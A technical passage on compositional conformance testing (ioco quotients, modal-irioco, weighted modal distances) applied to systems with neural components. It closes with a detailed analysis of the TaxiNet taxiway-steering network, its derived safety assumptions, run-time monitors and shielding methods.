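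These formulas are much shorter than the ioco construction, partly because they don't have to account for silence. But they don't guarantee a usable answer. Chen, Chilton and colleagues (2012), in *A Compositional Specification Theory for Component Behaviours*, point out that the lists of inputs and outputs alone don't determine whether a quotient exists. In their theory the missing part may observe every input to the system, including those that go to the known part, as the drink part in the stricter tea machine needed to do.

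### A learned model as the missing part

Nobody seems to have published an ioco quotient for a system that contains a neural network, so we have to infer its usefulness there from the definitions. The two roles differ greatly under those definitions.

Suppose a supplier trains a network to run the drink part. The engineer can compute s/e before the network exists, because the construction uses only s and e. As with a proof of mutual acceptance, retraining the network does not affect the quotient, which stays the same until somebody changes the money part or the requirements for the whole machine. The analysis of the TaxiNet aircraft system follows the same plan, with a vision network as the missing component.

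The quotient can also make the testing task smaller. It contains an order only where the money part can send one, so the tester can ignore other sequences of orders. This advantage disappears if the network also receives camera images of the cup. The images are inputs to the whole machine and don't come from the money part, so s has to specify what may follow each image, and dividing by the money part removes none of them. The tester then has the same difficulty as with the obstacle sensor in the parking system.

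Strong decomposability matters more for a network than for ordinary code. If the drink part sends a second error, a programmer can usually fix it by deleting a line, but retraining a network to remove the error may also change its response to other orders. Before taking that risk, the developer needs to know whether the second error would have harmed the machine, and they can determine this only with a strong quotient.

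### A learned model as the known part

Now suppose instead that the drink part is still to be bought, and the existing money part is a network that recognises coins in camera images. Dividing s by this network requires a transition system that gives the network's possible reactions to every input in every state. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs even for a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, a number with more than 24,000 digits. The developers have the network's weights but no description of which of these images lead to an order.

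They could use a coarser model instead. In the safest one that still rules out refunds, the network may send an order at any time, with or without a coin. The rules then give a correct but useless quotient. An order might arrive when nobody has paid, and s forbids tea in that case, so the drink part may never serve any, and only a machine that sells nothing is certain to conform. If the network can also trigger refunds, no drink part can guarantee conformance, because the network might refund a coin that nobody inserted.

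The version by Beneš and colleagues offers a way between these extremes. The known part enters their quotient only as a specification c, and the guarantee covers every known part that conforms to c:

i **ioco** s/c if and only if i ∥ j **ioco** s for every j with j **ioco** c

Raclet's modal quotient, in *Synthesis of component adaptor via quotient of specifications*, also works for every known part that meets its specification. So the developers need only a specification, such as "sends an order only after a coin", that the network meets and that is strong enough to allow a useful drink part. They don't need a full model of the network.

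The difficulty now is showing that the network meets c. If the network misclassifies a metal washer as a coin, it sends an order that c forbids. The drink part then serves free tea, which is correct under s/c, so no test of the drink part can reveal the problem. Testing against the quotient can catch the network's mistakes when the network is the missing part, but when it is the known part, its mistakes make the quotient wrong, and every later test of the other part uses the wrong specification.

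An engineer can avoid much of this by enclosing the network in ordinary software and dividing by the specification of the combination. For instance, a weight sensor could block every order made without a coin of the right weight. The specification of the combined money part would then depend only on the sensor and a few lines of code. The network could still make the machine refuse good coins, but s permits that.

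### Signals without end

Noroozi and colleagues also require the implementations of both parts to be shared output bounded, which means that they never send each other an endless, uninterrupted run of signals. Hiding would turn such a run into an endless series of internal steps, which the theory rules out. The machine would then produce neither an output nor δ, so it could not violate any specification at that point.

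Tests against the quotient don't enforce this condition. A drink part that sends "error" forever passes every test against the quotient of the original tea machine, because another error is always allowed. A tester testing the drink part alone will see that the errors keep coming. In the assembled machine the errors are hidden, so a tester with a time-out would record silence, although the model of the machine contains no δ at that point.

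A feed-forward network that returns one answer per input is always bounded, but a language model that decides after each message whether to send another may not be. Suppose that after every signal it has a 90% chance of sending one more. The probability of a hundred further signals in a row is about 1 in 38,000, and the probability of an endless run is zero. But ioco does not use probabilities, so the condition fails simply because the transition system contains a path on which the model always sends another signal.

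A counter in ordinary code can restore it, for example by blocking all signals after the twentieth in a row. The tester then tests the component and counter together, as one component. The counter should go back to zero only after an output that the customer can see, and not when a reply arrives. Otherwise it would miss an endless exchange in which the money part answers each error with a new order and the drink part answers each order with a new error, since each part sends only one signal at a time. Beneš and colleagues rule out such exchanges by requiring that the assembled pair contain no loop of hidden outputs.

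## A drinks machine with required, optional and forbidden behaviour

The tea machine could take every coin without serving a drink and still conform, because an ioco specification cannot require any particular output. Leaving an input out of the specification doesn't forbid it either, so an engineer cannot require the machine to reject a second coin. Luthmann, Mennicke and Lochau try to address both limitations in *Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing*. Their models distinguish required steps from optional ones and can require a device to refuse an input.

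### May-steps and must-steps

The distinction comes from modal transition systems, which Larsen and Thomsen developed in the late 1980s. A may-step is one the device is allowed to take, and a must-step is one it has to be able to take. Every must-step is also a may-step, since a required step cannot be forbidden.

*Modal I/O Automata for Interface and Product Line Theories* (Larsen, Nyman and Wasowski, 2007) illustrates the distinction between required and optional behaviour with a network client that can send a package and then waits for an acknowledgement. If the specification only limits what the client may send, a client that never sends anything conforms. Making the send a must-step rules that client out.

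Engineers make a modal specification more definite by modal refinement. A specification S refines a specification T if some relation R pairs their initial states and satisfies two conditions for every pair (s, t) in R and every label a:

- If t has a must-step a to t′, then s has a must-step a to some s′ with (s′, t′) in R.
- If s has a may-step a to s′, then t has a may-step a to some t′ with (s′, t′) in R.

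The engineer either makes each optional step required or deletes it. Once no optional steps remain, the result is an ordinary transition system, which can represent a finished device.

### The failure state

Luthmann and his co-authors adapt the models in *Nondeterministic Modal Interfaces* (Bujtor, Fendrich and colleagues, 2014). In those models, an input with no step is forbidden, and an input that the designer doesn't care about leads to a "universal state", which any behaviour refines. Luthmann and his co-authors reverse this convention to match ioco. An input with no step is unspecified, and a forbidden input has a must-step to a failure state, where no input or output can follow. The tester observes the refusal, written φ, in the same way as silence.

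They had to give up the universal state because it has no output steps and would therefore count as silent in conformance testing. A device that responded to an input nobody cared about would then fail.

Their drinks machine uses all of these options. A customer inserts €2, receives change and orders tea or coffee. The table compares the specification with a machine that conforms to it:

| Event | Specification | Machine |
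|---|---|---|
| €2 at the start | Required | Accepts it |
| €1 at the start | Optional | Refuses it |
| €1 after the €2 | Unspecified | Refuses it |
| Cup of tea after a tea order | Required | Required |
| Error message after a tea order | Optional | Optional |
| Cup of coffee after a coffee order | Optional | Never happens |
| Error message after a coffee order | Optional | Optional |

The machine's model still has optional steps because the theory also covers devices under development. In a further refinement, the developers require the error message after a coffee order and remove the one after a tea order.

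The machine refuses the extra €1 because anything could follow if it accepted the coin. Luthmann and his co-authors mention a variant that accepts it and then pours an unlimited amount of tea. That variant would also conform, because the specification leaves this input open. An engineer who wants to exclude it has to write the refusal into the specification.

### Two conditions for conformance

The new relation is called modal-irioco. In the definition, ◇ means that all may-steps count and □ that only must-steps count, while "after" follows may-steps throughout:

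i **modal-irioco** s if and only if

1. for every σ in Straces◇(s), out◇(i after σ) ⊆ out◇(s after σ), and
2. for every σ in Straces◇(i), out□(s after σ) ⊆ out□(i after σ).

Condition 1 is the same as ioco, which requires the specification to allow every output the implementation may produce. Condition 2 is new and requires that any output required by the specification also be required in the implementation, but only after traces the implementation can produce. The implementation must also have a step for every input in every state, possibly after internal steps. A step to the failure state is enough.

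Silence and refusal count as outputs in both conditions. A machine that refused the €2 coin would violate condition 1, because the specification requires that input and so doesn't allow refusal (φ) after it. Refusing €1 at the start is allowed because the input is optional, which makes φ optional too. Silence is optional wherever all outputs are optional, so a machine may accept a coffee order and then do nothing, but it may not do this with a tea order.

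Luthmann and his co-authors prove that the relation is a preorder if the specifications also have a step for every input. A device that conforms to a detailed specification then also conforms to any coarser specification that the detailed one conforms to. The original ioco doesn't generally have this property. They leave generating tests for the new relation to future work.

### Conformance without refinement, and the reverse

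Modal refinement and modal-irioco look like two versions of one idea, but neither implies the other.

In the counterexample to "conformance implies refinement", an output o can lead into either of two branches, and an input i follows on both. Conformance considers the branches together. The specification may be silent on one of them after o·i, so silence is acceptable after that trace, and the implementation conforms. Refinement fails because it compares the branches one at a time, and the outputs then don't match.

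A smaller machine shows the same effect. Suppose that after a coin, a specification moves either to a state that must serve tea or to one that must serve coffee, and the tester can't tell which. A device that moves to a single state where it can serve either drink has the same possible outputs after a coin as the specification, so it conforms. But it is not a refinement, because neither state of the specification allows both drinks.

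The opposite counterexample uses under-specification. After o, the specification again has two branches, but only one specifies the input i. Refinement lets the implementation do anything after i on the other branch. Conformance still checks the trace o·i, because the specification can produce it on the branch that specifies i, and an output that this branch forbids is a failure. The relation uioco avoids this conflict by not testing such traces, whereas modal-irioco tests them, as ioco does.

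Luthmann and his co-authors prove a weaker result. If i conforms to s, then for every refinement i′ of i there is some refinement s′ of s to which i′ conforms. Developers can therefore settle the open choices in a conforming design however they like, and the result will conform to the specification with its open choices settled in some way, though not necessarily to the specification as first written.

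### Composing the parts

The composition theorem has the familiar form. If i₁ conforms to s₁ and i₂ to s₂, then i₁ ∥ i₂ conforms to s₁ ∥ s₂, provided that:

- both implementations are strongly must-input-enabled, so that every state except the failure state has a must-step for every input, with no internal step before it
- the specifications are compatible.

Compatibility depends on what remains of the composition after its errors are removed. An error is a pair of states in which one part may send a message that the other is not certain to accept. Luthmann and his co-authors illustrate this with a customer who pays €1 and waits for a cup. The machine takes the coin, a size and an order. It answers a tea order with a cup, but after a coffee order it resets and sends "retry", which the customer is never ready to receive. Removing this error deletes the state with the unreceivable message,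 then the state before the reset, and finally the coffee order. The customer and the machine are compatible because the customer can still order tea and get a cup. If the deletions had reached the initial state, the theorem would not apply.

Coffee is now an unspecified input, so the guarantee for the assembled system does not cover it, much as friendly composition excluded unsafe inputs. If the engineer also hides the messages between the parts, the specifications must be strongly must-input-enabled and have no internal steps, and neither may refuse a message that the other can send.

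A feed-forward network meets the strong condition because it can take a new image at any time. A language model often can't take the next message until it has finished generating its answer. A queue in front of the model would accept the message at once, but the queue would then be part of the component under test.

### Dividing by a known part

The modal quotient, written s // c, also works on pairs of states, one from the specification s and one from the known part c. Its preconditions are stricter than those of the ioco quotient. Both models must be finite and have no internal steps, and the known part must be deterministic, meaning that no label leads from one state to two different states. The known part may use only the specification's labels, and each of its outputs must be an output of the whole.

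The missing part must accept every message the known part may send, including optional ones. Luthmann and his co-authors divide the combined system of customer and machine by the customer, with the €1 payment now optional. The quotient is a machine that must accept €1, takes a size and a tea order, and serves a cup. The construction then deletes any pair of states in which the specification requires a shared step that the known part doesn't provide, and any pair from which a required step leads to a deleted pair.

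With cᵢ for the implementation of the known part and cₛ for its specification, the decomposition theorem is:

If cᵢ **modal-irioco** cₛ and i // cᵢ **modal-irioco** s // cₛ, then i **modal-irioco** s.

Here i and cᵢ need a must-step for every input, possibly after internal steps, and every output of i must be required. The output condition is needed because the quotient loses information. An output of the known part becomes a required input of the missing part whether it was optional or required in the whole. If the specification requires an output that is only optional in i, the two quotients can look alike, so without this condition an implementation that doesn't conform could pass. A finished device always meets the output condition because it has no optional steps left.

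The tea machine theorem covered any drink part a supplier might deliver. This theorem is less convenient for a buyer because it concerns i // cᵢ, a component computed from a model of the whole implementation. To apply it to a delivered part, the tester has to assume that the part behaves like that quotient. The implication also holds in one direction only, so a part that fails may still be harmless.

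Determinism is a hard condition to meet when the known part is a network. Even if the network always gives the same output for the same image, the label "coin" covers many images, and only some of them lead to an order. The transition system therefore has two possible states after the same label. The engineer can restore determinism by merging them into one state with an optional order, but then the missing part cannot depend on an order ever arriving.

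### Required outputs and refused inputs in a network

Luthmann et al. don't discuss trained models, so this application is inferred from their definitions. Suppose a language model with its randomness switched off handles typed orders for the drinks machine. Each history then has exactly one continuation. If the specification requires both a cup of tea and an error message after a tea order, condition 2 requires the model to be able to produce either one after the same trace. A deterministic model can't do this, however it is trained.

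This depends on how finely the labels divide the inputs. If the label "tea order" covers a thousand wordings, the model may answer some with tea and others with an error. The transition system then has both outputs after the same trace, so the model meets the requirement, but only because its answer depends on the wording. With randomness switched on, the model could produce both outputs for a single wording, but, as in ioco, their probabilities don't matter.

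A deterministic model could meet the requirement "tea or an error, but at least one of them". Plain ioco can express this requirement by forbidding silence, as in the stricter tea machine. Modal-irioco can't express it, because if both outputs are optional, so is silence, and if the engineer makes one of them required, the other alone is no longer enough.

The missing tool is a disjunctive must-step, which lists several choices and requires at least one. *Structural Refinement for the Modal nu-Calculus* (Fahrenberg, Legay and Traonouez, 2014) uses one for a system that, after a request, must either keep working or grant the request. *Compositionality for Quantitative Specifications* (Fahrenberg, Křetínský and colleagues, 2014) explains that two ordinary must-steps would require both choices, while two may-steps would let the system stop altogether.

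Luthmann and his co-authors considered disjunctive steps but left them out. A tester can't tell from a trace whether a required step stands alone or belongs to a list of alternatives, yet refinement may delete the step only if it has alternatives. As a result, an implementation can conform while one of its refinements conforms to no refinement of the specification. Plain ioco is therefore the better choice for a deterministic network that must always give some answer.

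A network accepts any well-formed input, so it has no failure state of its own. If a specification says that the machine must refuse certain orders, something in front of the network has to block them. A tester who sends such an order and observes φ learns only about this guard, because the order never reaches the network. The verdict is still useful, especially if the guard is a few lines of code that an engineer can also read, but it no longer applies if somebody removes or bypasses the guard.

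A chatbot that replies "I can't help with that" has accepted the message as input and produced an output, so it has not refused the input in this sense. The message stays in its history and can influence later answers, whereas in the theory nothing comes after a refusal. The engineer should therefore specify the reply as an output by allowing only a declining answer after certain messages, which ioco can already express. Somebody then has to decide which messages call for such an answer and which texts count as one. The engineer can also model a guard's rejection as an output, because a guard that blocks one message and serves the next doesn't fit the failure state.

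### Measuring the deviation

A yes-or-no verdict is too strict when a specification contains quantities. Fahrenberg, Křetínský and their co-authors describe a system that must grant a request within five time units. A device that takes slightly longer fails, just like one that never answers, even if the excess is only a measurement error.

Bauer, Fahrenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Weighted Modal Transition Systems*, replace the verdict with a distance. Their specifications attach an interval of whole numbers to each step. In an email system, for example, receiving a message must take one to three time units, and checking it may take up to five. They compare four implementations:

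- One keeps to every interval, so its distance is 0.
- One delivers a message one unit too late after checking it.
- One takes one unit too long to receive a message. Its distance is greater, because the error comes earlier.
- One can go on checking a message forever without delivering it. Its distance is infinite, because the error is in the actions and not in the numbers.

The distance from a state s to a state t is the larger of two worst cases. One takes each may-step of s and finds the closest may-step of t. The other takes each must-step of t and finds the closest must-step of s. The cost of matching two steps is:

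(deviation of the intervals) + λ × (distance between the next states)

The discount factor λ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later errors less weight. An interval [x₁, y₁] deviates from [x₂, y₂] by max(x₂ − x₁, y₁ − y₂, 0), and the deviation between different actions is infinite. The distance is the smallest solution of these equations. With λ = 0.9, a device that is one unit late at every step has a distance of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

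This theory extends modal refinement, not modal-irioco. It has no silence and doesn't separate inputs from outputs. Within it, Bauer and colleagues prove that deviations at most add up when parts run together:

d(S₁ ∥ S₃, S₂ ∥ S₄) ≤ d(S₁, S₂) + d(S₃, S₄)

If one part is within 2 of its specification and the other within 3, the whole is within 5 of the composed specification. Here, composition means that the parts take each step together and their numbers add. This suits energy use, but other applications need other rules.

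They prove that a missing part is exactly as far from the quotient as the assembled system is from the overall specification. This holds if the known part is deterministic, the quotient exists, the specifications are free of contradictions and the missing part's distance from the quotient is finite. The last condition matters because in one of their examples the assembled system is only 1 away from its specification while the missing part is infinitely far from the quotient. If the overall specification is too tight for a usable quotient to exist, the engineer can sometimes get one by widening the intervals.

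A system can be close to meeting each of two specifications but far from meeting their conjunction, which requires both at once. Bauer and his co-authors give an example at distance 1 from each specification and at infinite distance from the conjunction. *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (2022) describes this as apparently a fundamental limitation of any reasonable theory of this kind. An engineer therefore can't measure a component against its speed limit and its energy limit separately and conclude that it nearly meets the two together.

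A program can compute the distance when both models are finite and written down. With a black box, the tester has only traces. Each trace gives a lower bound on the distance. For example, a device that was two units late at its first step is at least 2 away from the specification. A certificate requires an upper bound, which covers the worst case over everything the device might do.

Discounting limits how much the later steps of a long run can add to the distance. If no single deviation can exceed 5 and λ is 0.9, everything after the fiftieth step adds at most about 0.26. But this limit applies only to errors in the numbers. If the machine that behaves well for a thousand coins is one unit late on the next, the error adds less than 10⁻⁴⁵ to the distance, whereas a forbidden refund makes the distance infinite, however late it comes.

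A network that reports "safe" when it should report "beep" has likewise produced the wrong action, so its distance is infinite. The engineer could assign a finite distance to this mistake, but the controller would still take a different branch, and the sum of the parts' distances would no longer limit what the car does next. The method suits networks that output a quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle in centimetres. Even for these networks, developers usually report the average error on a set of test images, while the theorems require the largest error on any image. As with the obstacle sensor's beeps, tests on a sample can't establish that maximum.

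## TaxiNet: deriving what a vision network must do to keep an aircraft on the taxiway

TaxiNet is a 24-layer network that Boeing developed for an experimental system that steers planes along taxiways. From a camera picture of the taxiway, it estimates the plane's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between the plane's heading and the centreline in degrees. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derived, without analysing the network, what it must do to keep the plane safe. Like the buyer of the drink part in the tea machine, they had requirements for the whole system and a model of the known part.

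### The taxiway as a grid

The system repeats a loop in which the camera takes a picture, TaxiNet estimates the plane's position, the controller chooses a command, and the plane moves. The industrial partner's safety limits require the plane to stay within 8 metres of the centreline and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

Păsăreanu and colleagues model the controller and the plane's movement as labelled transition systems, so they have to divide the continuous positions into a finite number of cells. Their coarsest grid has three bands across the taxiway, with the middle one reaching 2.7 metres to either side of the line. It also has three headings: left, roughly straight (within about 11.7 degrees) and right. The controller's command depends only on the cell that TaxiNet reports:

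| Estimated position | Pointing left | Pointing straight | Pointing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left band | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Middle band | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right band | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

If the modelled plane is pointing straight and turns left or right, it moves one band in that direction and ends up pointing that way. If it then continues without turning, it moves another band over, and if it turns back, it straightens out. It breaks the heading limit by turning further in the direction it already points, and it leaves the taxiway by moving outwards from an outer band.

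With perfect estimates, an automatic search of the model finds no way to break either limit. Păsăreanu and colleagues then allow any estimate in any position, which covers even the worst possible network.

### Working back from the error

They want the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on a component under which the rest of the system keeps a safety property. The component here is TaxiNet together with the camera. The assumption is itself a transition system, and its labels are the plane's true cells and the estimated cells. The algorithm has five steps:

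1. Run the model of the controller and plane in parallel with an error automaton, which enters an error state as soon as the plane breaks a limit. Hide all labels except the true and estimated cells.
2. Propagate the error backwards. If a state can reach the error state through internal steps or true-cell steps alone, treat it as an error too. The network only reads the true position, so it can't prevent these steps. It can only avoid the estimate that led to them.
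3. Make the result deterministic by tracking sets of possible states, as a tester does. A set that contains an error state counts as an error.
4. Complete the result. Where the modelled system can never produce some label, add a step to a sink state that allows anything afterwards.
5. Remove the error state and all steps into it.

Suppose the plane starts in the middle band, pointing straight, and TaxiNet wrongly estimates that it is pointing left. The controller turns right, which puts the plane in the right band, pointing right. Going straight would then take it off the taxiway, and another right turn would exceed the heading limit. Backward propagation moves both errors to the estimates that cause these commands, and the last step deletes those estimates, leaving only the ones that make the controller turn left.

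With M₁ for the controller and plane, M₂ for the camera and network, P for the safety limits and A for the assumption, the theorem is:

M₂ satisfies A if and only if M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P

An ioco quotient gives both directions only under extra conditions, because the known part's outputs may hide a forbidden silence of the missing part. This problem doesn't arise here because a component satisfies a safety property if all its traces are allowed, and these traces contain no δ. The proof does rely on true positions and estimates alternating in this system, and the theorem requires an assumption that refers to both.

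Because the assumption leaves out silence, a network that freezes and never produces another estimate still satisfies it. The modelled plane is then safe because it moves only after receiving a command, but a real plane keeps rolling. An engineer would need a separate requirement to cover this case, such as a deadline for every estimate.

### A requirement that tolerates a wrong position

The assumption describes sequences of positions and estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues also extract local requirements from it, each of which concerns a single picture. For a plane in the right band and pointing right, the requirement is:

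If the true distance is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right and the true heading is between 11.66 and 35 degrees to the right, the estimate must be one of:

- right band, pointing right
- right band, pointing straight
- middle band, pointing right

TaxiNet may therefore report a distance of 1 metre when the plane is 6 metres from the line, as long as it recognises the heading. All three estimates make the controller turn left, the only safe command.

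Păsăreanu and colleagues publish measured probabilities for TaxiNet's estimates, treating distance and heading as independent. These probabilities imply that, in this position, TaxiNet's estimate is the correct cell about 31% of the time but meets the local requirement about 74% of the time. A developer who looked only at accuracy would count many harmless estimates as failures.

A network that meets every local requirement also satisfies the assumption, so a tester can use single pictures labelled with the true position instead of the whole sequences needed to test the assumption directly. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest also using the relaxed requirements to train networks, but leave this to future work. Their industrial partner already uses the requirements to help decide what to demand of the network.

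### Monitoring instead of proving

To show that the whole system is safe, an engineer must show that the controller and plane are safe under the assumption and that the camera and network satisfy it. The algorithm supplies the first result. Păsăreanu and colleagues call formally checking the second infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They propose watching the estimates while the plane is taxiing and stopping the system at the first one that the assumption forbids.

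Such a run-time monitor usually can't observe the plane's true position, which is the reason for having TaxiNet in the first place. They therefore compute a second assumption that refers only to estimates. In general it is stricter, because it must forbid any sequence of estimates that would be unsafe for some possible sequence of positions. For some systems it forbids everything. For TaxiNet it is small and, on a laptop, quick to compute:

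| Bands across the taxiway | States of controller and plane | States of the assumption | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.079 |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.143 |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.919 |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.529 |

The published transitions for the coarsest grid show why the assumption is so small. The modelled plane can reach seven of the nine cells, and each state of the assumption represents one of them. The plane starts in a known cell, and each command moves it in exactly one way, so the monitor can compute the true cell from past commands. It needs the estimates only to determine the next command.

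This makes the monitor depend heavily on the model of the plane. Suppose a side wind pushes the real plane from the middle band into the right band. The model contains no wind, so the monitor still places the plane in the middle band, pointing straight, where every command is safe for one step. If TaxiNet now wrongly reports "middle band, pointing left", the controller turns right. The monitor permits this, and the plane can leave the taxiway. Adding a second position sensor and using the first assumption, which includes the true cells, would not prevent this. The model cannot produce the new cell at this point, so the completion step allows anything after it. The sensor would help if the monitor instead checked each estimate against the local requirement for the measured cell. For a plane in the right band, pointing straight, that requirement forbids every estimate that makes the controller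 turn right.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models, to confirm that the monitored model never breaks either limit. The certificate therefore covers a model of the controller, the plane and the monitor. It would hold even if the network produced random numbers, so it is no evidence that TaxiNet works.

### How often the monitor stops the plane

The quality of the network determines how long the plane can taxi before the monitor intervenes. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) found that TaxiNet's estimates were off by an average of 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees across 11,108 pictures. On a grid with five bands, the network chose the correct band for 62% of the pictures and the correct heading for 70%. It recognised 96% of left headings but only 52% of right headings, perhaps because of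 where the camera was mounted.

With these measurements in the model, the probability that the monitor has stopped the plane tends to 1 as the run gets longer. This is true for both versions of the network that Păsăreanu and colleagues compared, but the probability rises much more slowly for the more accurate one. On the coarsest grid, multiplying the published probabilities gives about an 8% chance that the monitor stops the plane by the second estimate.

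A stop ends the run in the model, but a real plane still has to brake or hand control to a pilot. A monitor that stopped the plane every few seconds would also be useless, even if it were safe. The measurements are therefore important to the operator, even though the safety proof doesn't use them.

The closed-loop study also tries a different safeguard, which uses rules derived from the network's internal values to flag estimates that are likely to be wrong. If a picture triggers a rule, the system takes another picture, and it stops retrying after a set number of failures. About 82% of the pictures pass this check, and 76% of those give correct headings, compared with 70% without the check. A black-box tester can't use this safeguard because it requires access to the network's internal values.

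### One picture for a whole class

A tester who can't try every input usually divides the inputs into classes and tests a few from each. The uniformity hypothesis justifies this by assuming that if a device handles one member of a class correctly, it handles them all correctly. The tester could support this assumption for the simple distance sensor in the parking system by reading the code.

For TaxiNet, the obvious classes are the cells of the grid, and the measurements refute the uniformity hypothesis for them. The data contain 1,972 pictures of a plane pointing right. TaxiNet output "right" for 1,017 of them, "straight" for 744 and "left" for 211. If the class were uniform, the output would have been the same for all 1,972. A tester who chose one of the 1,017 would have wrongly concluded that TaxiNet outputs "right" for the whole class.

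Smaller classes help, but only partly. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the pictures into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of the bright pictures and 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the plane would stray too far from the centreline over 40 steps, if it almost certainly started on the line and pointing straight:

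| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark pictures pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is correct only if the lighting varies at random from one step to the next, in the same proportions as in the data, so it doesn't describe a sunny day or a night. The same network has a different error rate at an airport that is darker than the test set.

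Adversarial images break the hypothesis more thoroughly. Someone has altered these pictures slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer. Any class that a tester defines by what a picture shows, such as "bright, right band, pointing right", may contain them. More test pictures from the same camera are unlikely to reveal them, because adversarial images come from an attacker's search rather than from ordinary taxiing. Verification tools can sometimes prove that a network's answer stays the same for all small changes to one picture, but this establishes uniformity only for the tiny class of images around that picture.

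The monitor doesn't depend on uniformity, since its safety proof allows arbitrary estimates. An attacker can still make the monitor stop the plane at any time. If the real plane has drifted from its modelled position, an altered image could also produce a wrong estimate that the monitor permits.

### Tolerances in value and time

The grid can also make the local requirement reject a small error and accept a large one. Suppose the plane is 2.8 metres to the right of the line and pointing 12 degrees to the right, and TaxiNet reports 2.6 metres and 11 degrees. The estimate is off by only 0.2 metres and 1 degree, but it falls in the cell "middle band, pointing straight". The controller goes straight, and the local requirement counts this as a failure. In the same cell, the requirement accepts a distance estimate that is wrong by 5 metres.

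Control engineers have a notion of conformance that avoids cells. Two continuous systems conform up to a time tolerance τ and a value tolerance ε if, under the same input, every trajectory y of one has a matching trajectory y′ of the other, and the same holds with the systems exchanged. The trajectories match if for every time t there is a time t′ such that:

|t − t′| ≤ τ and |y(t) − y′(t′)| ≤ ε

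The same condition must hold for every time on y′. This definition allows small delays and measurement errors, and safety limits carry over with a margin. If a model of the plane always stays within 7 metres of the line and the real plane conforms to it with ε = 1 metre, the real plane stays within 8 metres.

A transition system without clocks can't express a late estimate, so this is an advantage for a moving plane. But the definition treats an error of 1 metre the same everywhere, whereas the weakest assumption separates the errors that lead to an unsafe command from those that don't. TaxiNet's average error of 1.185 metres also can't serve as ε, which must cover the largest error. Tolerances look more useful for comparing the real plane with its model. The monitor's dead reckoning depends on that comparison, and a tester can make it without pictures.

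### Other stand-ins for the camera and network

The closed-loop study replaces the camera and network with a table of probabilities, which lists how often TaxiNet gave each estimate on the test pictures for each true position. Building the table needs only black-box access, and PRISM can then calculate how likely the plane is to break a limit. Unlike the weakest assumption, the result describes TaxiNet itself, but it holds only if the test pictures are representative and conditions never change. Because the probabilities are estimated from a sample, Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals, but they could do so only for runs of up to four steps within a two-hour limit.

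Another approach starts from the network's typical behaviour and widens it as far as safety allows. Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, applied it to a lane-keeping car and a farm robot. Their abstraction gives a set of permitted estimates for each true position. They fit simple linear functions to the network's outputs to find the centre of the set, then choose the largest set around it that keeps the system safe. They then measure how often the network's estimates fall inside the set. In some conditions more than 90% did, but in others the match was poor.

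Păsăreanu and colleagues object that this yields only a statistical measure of how close the real network is to the abstraction. They are right, but they don't prove that TaxiNet satisfies their own assumption either. They make up for this with a monitor, and an engineer could probably monitor the abstraction of Hsieh and colleagues too if the true position were available. The weakest assumption has the advantage of permitting every safe behaviour, while a set centred on one network's typical behaviour may exclude a different network that is equally safe.

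Later work on the taxiing system tries to reduce the number of stops or to act before one is necessary. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) have the network output a set of positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A shield then permits only commands that are safe for every position in the set. Sometimes no command is, and the plane cannot proceed. They suggest treating this as a warning and returning control to a person. The guarantee for the set holds only if the images in operation resemble those used for calibration, and the plane's own steering can violate this condition by taking it to positions that were rare in the data.

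Scarbro and Mangal's *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) avoids that problem by estimating a separate error rate for each true position, since these rates stay the same when the plane visits some positions more often. The shield combines them with past commands and estimates to track how likely each position is, so it can partly correct for a wrong estimate. It uses an interval for each rate to allow for the limited data. If the true rates lie within the intervals, every permitted command meets a stated level of safety. But a change in lighting can push the rates outside the intervals, and the method assumes an exact model of the plane's movement. The version with a full guarantee was too slow for the largest of the four systems tested.

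Other researchers attempt the proof that Păsăreanu and colleagues called infeasible. They replace the camera with a second network that generates pictures from positions, so a verifier can analyse the two networks together. A TaxiNet colour picture has 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, but the taxiing benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) has four inputs, two that describe the plane's state and two that control the variation between pictures.

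Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, make such a generator easier to interpret by tying its variation to physical quantities such as lighting. On an emergency braking system with an existing generator, they classified every region of the state space as safe or unsafe, including the 38% that the best earlier method had left undecided. With their own generator, they classified over 80% of the state space for a colour version of the system. For taxiing, they measured only how closely the generated images matched real frames from the benchmark. As they acknowledge, a proof of this kind applies to the real system only as far as the generator reproduces what the camera sees. Nobody can prove how faithful the generator is, so testers have to support that assumption with measurements.

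### What aviation regulators ask for

Safety proofs don't always include such conditions. The 2025 survey *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* found that assumptions about perception appear less often with safety guarantees than with performance claims, and that explicit assumptions about neural networks are rare. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) found a similar gap in traditional safety monitors, which often check a system's decisions but not its estimates of the world.

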